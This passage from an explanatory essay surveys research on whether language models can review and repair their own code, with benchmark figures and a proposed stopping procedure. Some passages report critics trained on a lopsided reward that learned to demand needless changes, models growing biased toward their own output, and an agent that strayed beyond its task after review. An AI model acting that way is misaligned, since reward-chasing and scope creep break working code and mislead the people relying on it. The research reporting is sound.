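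Huang and colleagues also tested whether models could correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on the full set of 1,319. Earlier studies had reported gains on such problems, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% and GPT-3.5 to 84.3%. Using the answer key makes q zero in the balance, because the loop stops before it can change a correct answer.

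Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the feedback prompt on GPT-4 Turbo, including one with the instruction to assume the answer "could be either correct or incorrect", but none gave better results than the first attempt.

Huang and colleagues found that letting several copies of a model criticise one another gave better results than a single answer, but worse results than a majority vote among an equal number of responses. On the same kind of problem, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single answer, 83.0% after a debate that used nine responses, and 88.2% with a majority vote among nine separate answers.

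Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the dispute and found that weak first attempts and hidden correct answers explained much of it. They concluded that no major study had shown a prompted model improving its own answers on general tasks under fair conditions. Self-correction did work under any of three conditions:

- The model gets reliable feedback from outside, such as the result of running its code.
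- Developers have trained it for correction on a large dataset, often with more than 100,000 examples.
- The answer is much easier to check than to produce. A list of politicians born in New York is one example, because the model can check each name separately.

Kamoi and colleagues found that the main limit was the quality of the feedback. Models could usually improve an answer when given reliable criticism, which suggests that r and q were more of a problem than f.

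One of their rules is now out of date, though. They considered it fair to give only the correction step a code interpreter, because a model couldn't easily use one while writing its first answer. Today's coding agents run code as they write it, so a fair test of review should give the first attempt the same tools as the correction step.

A model's own scores can also hide a lack of progress. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied six models on translation, mathematics and constrained writing. Self-refinement made the text more fluent but increased the models' bias toward their own output. Accurate outside feedback and larger models reduced the bias. The tasks didn't include code, but the result is a reason to distrust a loop that runs until the model that wrote the code approves it. Having the model review the code in a fresh context removes one source of leniency but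 doesn't supply any evidence about the code.

### How much code the loop fixes and breaks

*SELF-REDRAFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models fixed wrong code and how often they broke correct code when revising their own work. Six models wrote solutions to 1,055 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, then criticised and rewrote them for up to 16 rounds without running any code. The first two columns of figures in the table are the paper's results for these two rates. The last column, calculated from them, is the starting accuracy at which fixes and breakages would cancel out.

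| Model | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.3% | 1.1% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 19.5% | 1.7% | 92% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.9% | 1.6% | 86% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.2% | 1.7% | 71% |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 18.7% | 2.7% | 87% |
| Qwen3-Next | 26.5% | 0.3% | 99% |

These models broke correct code less often than the reviewer and author in the example, which broke 6% of it in a single round. But even after 16 rounds, three of the six models had fixed fewer than one in ten wrong programs. The break-even figures are rough guides, because a different set of problems would change the rates of both breaking and fixing code.

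Chen and colleagues then let the models discard a solution and start again if the whole approach seemed wrong. All six models fixed more wrong programs but also broke more correct ones. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, fixed 6.7% and broke 3.8%. The average net gain over ordinary refinement was 0.6 percentage points.

Sampling several separate solutions was much more promising, since eight attempts at a problem often included a correct one, but it is hard to tell which one is correct.

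### Choosing among candidates

*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could choose among its own solutions by criticising them, and found no improvement. The model, with 4 billion parameters, wrote ten solutions to each problem, judged each one 64 times, and chose the one with the most favourable verdicts.

The failure is striking because Ruan and colleagues had trained this model to judge code, replacing 20% of its ordinary reinforcement learning data with exercises in deciding whether a solution was right. That training did improve its programming. The model solved 59.0% of the LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 56.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning alone and 54.2% before either kind of training.

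Averaging many verdicts removes random variation but leaves systematic mistakes. Suppose a model approves a certain wrong solution 70% of the time and an unusual but correct one 60% of the time. If each solution gets 64 critiques, the wrong one will receive about 45 approvals and the correct one about 38. A system that picks the solution with more approvals would tend to choose the wrong one, and adding more critiques would make that mistake more likely.

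*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more success. Its verifier compares two attempts at a task and scores each on a 20-point scale. It uses the probability the model assigns to every score, whereas an ordinary judge reports only the most likely score and often produces ties. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the finer scale raised the share of pairs the verifier ordered correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. Sixteen repetitions raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%.

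Unlike Critique-Coder, this verifier sees the whole record of an attempt, including the commands that the agent ran. In one pair of attempts, both agents rewrote a slow database query. One waited five minutes for the old query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. The other never made that comparison on the real database. The verifier preferred the first attempt. It may have been judging how well the agents tested their work, which is probably easier than judging the queries themselves.

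### A critic for the reviewer

Adversarial Review, the procedure by Qiu and Gill that Vaughan summarised, is meant to filter out bad findings before they lead to changes in the code. A main agent writes the code, a reviewer comments on it, and a critic checks the review. The reviewer and critic argue for at most five rounds, and the code doesn't change until they finish. The main agent then edits the code, and the process starts again. If the reviewer and critic immediately agree that there is no flaw, the code is finished.

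All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the share of 105 LiveCodeBench problems solved, the F1 score of the review comments on 100 real pull requests, and the share of 500 SWE-bench Verified issues resolved. MARS is a rival method with three independent reviewers and a fourth agent that combines their reviews.

| Method | Problems solved | F1 of comments | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
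| No review | 77% | – | 71.6% |
| Self-Refine | 77% | – | – |
| One reviewer | 77% | 0.495 | – |
| Two reviewers | 75% | 0.503 | – |
| MARS | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Adversarial Review | 87% | 0.457 | 75.2% |

Ordinary review followed by repair added nothing on LiveCodeBench, whether the author or a separate reviewer did the reviewing. Adversarial Review solved about ten more problems than no review. (In one passage, Qiu and Gill credit MARS with 85%, but their table and their other comparisons give 82%.)

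The first version of Adversarial Review produced the worst comments on pull requests. In one case, the critic endorsed the reviewer's vague concerns and added another. In a second, the critic found a real bug but accepted the reviewer's dismissal of it, which cited no code. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus.

They changed the prompts so that a critic that disagreed with a finding had to cite code that contradicted it or label the objection a concern. The reviewer then had to answer a concern with code that confirmed the bug, or drop the finding. F1 rose to 0.533, the best of the five results. But they designed the new prompts after studying failures on this benchmark and scored them on the same 100 pull requests, so the gain may be smaller on other pull requests.

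None of the baselines used the same amount of compute as Adversarial Review. On SWE-bench Verified, Adversarial Review used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the run without review and resolved 18 more issues out of 500. Qiu and Gill show that no method they tested did better with fewer tokens, but they didn't test the obvious alternative of spending the same number of tokens on several independent patches and choosing among them. That comparison matters because Huang and colleagues found that debate did worse than majority voting when both used the same number of responses.

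In one case, Adversarial Review led an agent to fail a task it had solved without review. The task was to add an option to a tool that writes tables for the astronomy package Astropy. Without review, the agent wrote a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. With review, the reviewer asked what would happen if somebody called the `read()` method separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the task. The agent then added a new method, removed a class variable that other code could rely on, and failed the tests.

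### Training a critic for both kinds of mistake

A developer could instead train the critic on the results of its advice. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found problems with this when the reward depended only on the answer after revision. Some critics became too cautious, seldom spoiling correct answers but also correcting few wrong ones. Others became too aggressive, correcting more wrong answers but also spoiling more correct ones.

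One of the rewards they tried makes the aggression easy to understand. It gave 1 point when a wrong answer became right, 0.2 when a right answer stayed right, and nothing when the final answer was wrong. The critic therefore lost only a fifth as much by spoiling a right answer as it gained by fixing a wrong one. With the illustrative values of f and b, a critic would gain from demanding a change whenever the answer had more than about an 8% chance of being wrong, although accuracy improves only above 30%.

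Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. In the first, they rewarded it for correctly judging whether an answer was right. In the second, they kept that reward to preserve its judgment and added one for successful revisions. They report gains of 9.02% on familiar kinds of task and 5.70% on unfamiliar ones for Qwen2.5-7B. The experiments that exposed the two failures used school mathematics, so they are only indirect evidence about code.

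### Repair from words and repair from results

Execution results help mainly by lowering q, the false-alarm rate. Suppose the author model may edit only after a valid test has failed. The false-alarm rate might fall from 20% to 2%, while recall might fall from 60% to 50% because some real faults are hard to demonstrate. With f and b unchanged, code that starts at 95% rises to 96.2%, and the break-even point moves to about 98%.

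The experiments mostly find that repair works best with feedback from running the code. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) used placebo feedback to find out which part of a repair prompt helps small code models. Facts about failures from running the code helped, but the model's own written critique and seeing the failed code again did not. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) repeated an earlier comparison of feedback types and again found test results the most useful, with a repair rate of 66.6% against 65.0% in the original study. But simpler feedback was still competitive, so the details of a failure may add less than expected.

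For stronger models, the closest test from 2026 is in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, by Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026). They collected faulty programs written by people, by models, and by people editing a model's work, and had models repair them with and without the output of failing tests. The output improved repair, but the models without it received no written critique, so the experiment doesn't compare written critique with test output. Every program was faulty, so the experiment measures f but not b.

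A direct comparison would give a current frontier model the same mixture of sound and faulty programs with a written critique, a failing test, both, or neither, and count the programs fixed and broken in each condition. Every condition would have the same token budget. No such comparison seems to exist. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, also found no study that compares explicit refinement with a reasoning model's internal revision using the same number of tokens.

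A model may fail to fix a program even when it is shown how the program fails. *FindStatBench* (2026) gave models one chance to fix programs for combinatorics problems, showing them the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 37.8% to 42.7%. It retried about half the tasks, so only around one retry in ten succeeded. The stronger gpt-oss-120b gained 1.6 points. False alarms are very unlikely to explain the failed repairs, since the examples came with the tasks.

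Correct code can fail a test that a model wrote. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a LeetCode solution that passed all the public and hidden tests but failed a test generated from an unreliable reference program. A correction loop would have tried to repair this correct code. The ExeCRE system leaves out tests from reference programs whose reliability score is below 0.95, which greatly reduced the number of needless corrections.

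### Whether checking is easier than writing

Self-review depends on mistakes being easier to recognise than to avoid. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that this is true only of tasks that are exceptionally easy to check, as some coding tasks are.

A single failing input can prove that a program is wrong. For the original `split_bill`, a checker needs only the bill (100, 3), the specification and one addition. It doesn't have to know how to write a correct version. Finding the input may take skill, but anyone can confirm it afterwards. This helps to explain how GPT-5 mini could expose bugs in more programs than it could write correctly, and how OpenAI's reviewer could find many serious problems with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code.

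At other times, checking code requires the same understanding as writing it. In one SWE-bench issue that Qiu and Gill examined, clearing a chart in the plotting package Matplotlib made hidden labels reappear. The agents in two of the methods wrote patches that hid the labels again afterward. These patches failed the hidden tests, though they look reasonable. The correct fix was to stop the clearing from erasing the settings. To see why hiding the labels again is inadequate, a reviewer has to trace the same chain of calls as someone writing the correct patch. The reviewer in Adversarial Review initially made the same mistake as the agents, and the critic caught it.

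Missing requirements cause the same problem, because a checker can't apply a rule that nobody has told it.

What a tester can conclude from finding no faults depends on how it searched. If n random inputs all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the program fails on less than about 3/n of such inputs. After 3,000 random bills pass, that bound is about one bill in a thousand. It applies only to the properties the tester checked and to bills drawn in the same way.

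A written review with no findings gives no such bound. Its value depends on how many faults of that kind the reviewer tends to catch, which a team can estimate by planting some in the code and counting how many the reviewer finds.

### When to stop

These considerations lead to a fairly strict procedure for automatic repair:

1. Change the code only when a test fails and its expected result follows from the specification, or when a person has confirmed the finding.
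2. After each change, run the new test and all the earlier ones. If a test that used to pass now fails, restore the previous version, unless the specification shows that the test was wrong.
3. If two repairs of the same fault fail, have a model write the function again from the specification and the collected tests.
4. Stop when a search with a fixed budget finds no new failure, or when the money runs out. Keep the best version so far, which may not be the last.

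The limit of two repairs is a judgment call, and the right number depends on the model and the fault. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found that reasoning models kept improving from round to round, while others levelled off early. Syntax errors and crashes often disappeared quickly, but logic errors persisted. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that failed assertions were the hardest errors to repair. A team can therefore allow more attempts for a crash than for a logic error such as a wrong total.

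Starting again is a sensible fallback because repairing code and writing it are partly different abilities. Choi and colleagues found that models often solved a task from scratch after failing to repair a faulty program for it, and often repaired a program for a task they had failed to solve from scratch. In Chen's experiment, however, fresh drafts also replaced more correct programs with faulty ones, though nothing ran the code there. A team with tests can reject a new draft that breaks something that worked in the old one.

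An open request to "improve this code" sets no stopping point and encourages the model to change code that works. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites an experiment in which GPT-4o was repeatedly asked to improve ten secure C and Java programs. After five iterations, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%.

Rerunning all the earlier tests lowers b, the share of needless repairs that break sound code. If the tests catch two thirds of those breaking repairs, b falls from 30% to 10% and the break-even point rises from 87.5% to 95.5%. The tests already exist, and running them usually costs far less than another review.

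Successive edits can do a lot of damage. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) had models apply a series of follow-up requests of the kind developers make. Functional correctness fell by 19.2% for GPT-5 Nano, the best of them, and by 69.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. The requests were for changes, not bug fixes, but a repair is also an edit to code that partly works. If a team runs only the newest test after each edit, it won't notice when a later repair undoes an earlier one.

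Old tests catch regressions only in the behavior they check. They can also require faulty behavior, as the test that expects 33, 33, 33 does, so the second rule makes an exception for a test that contradicts the specification.
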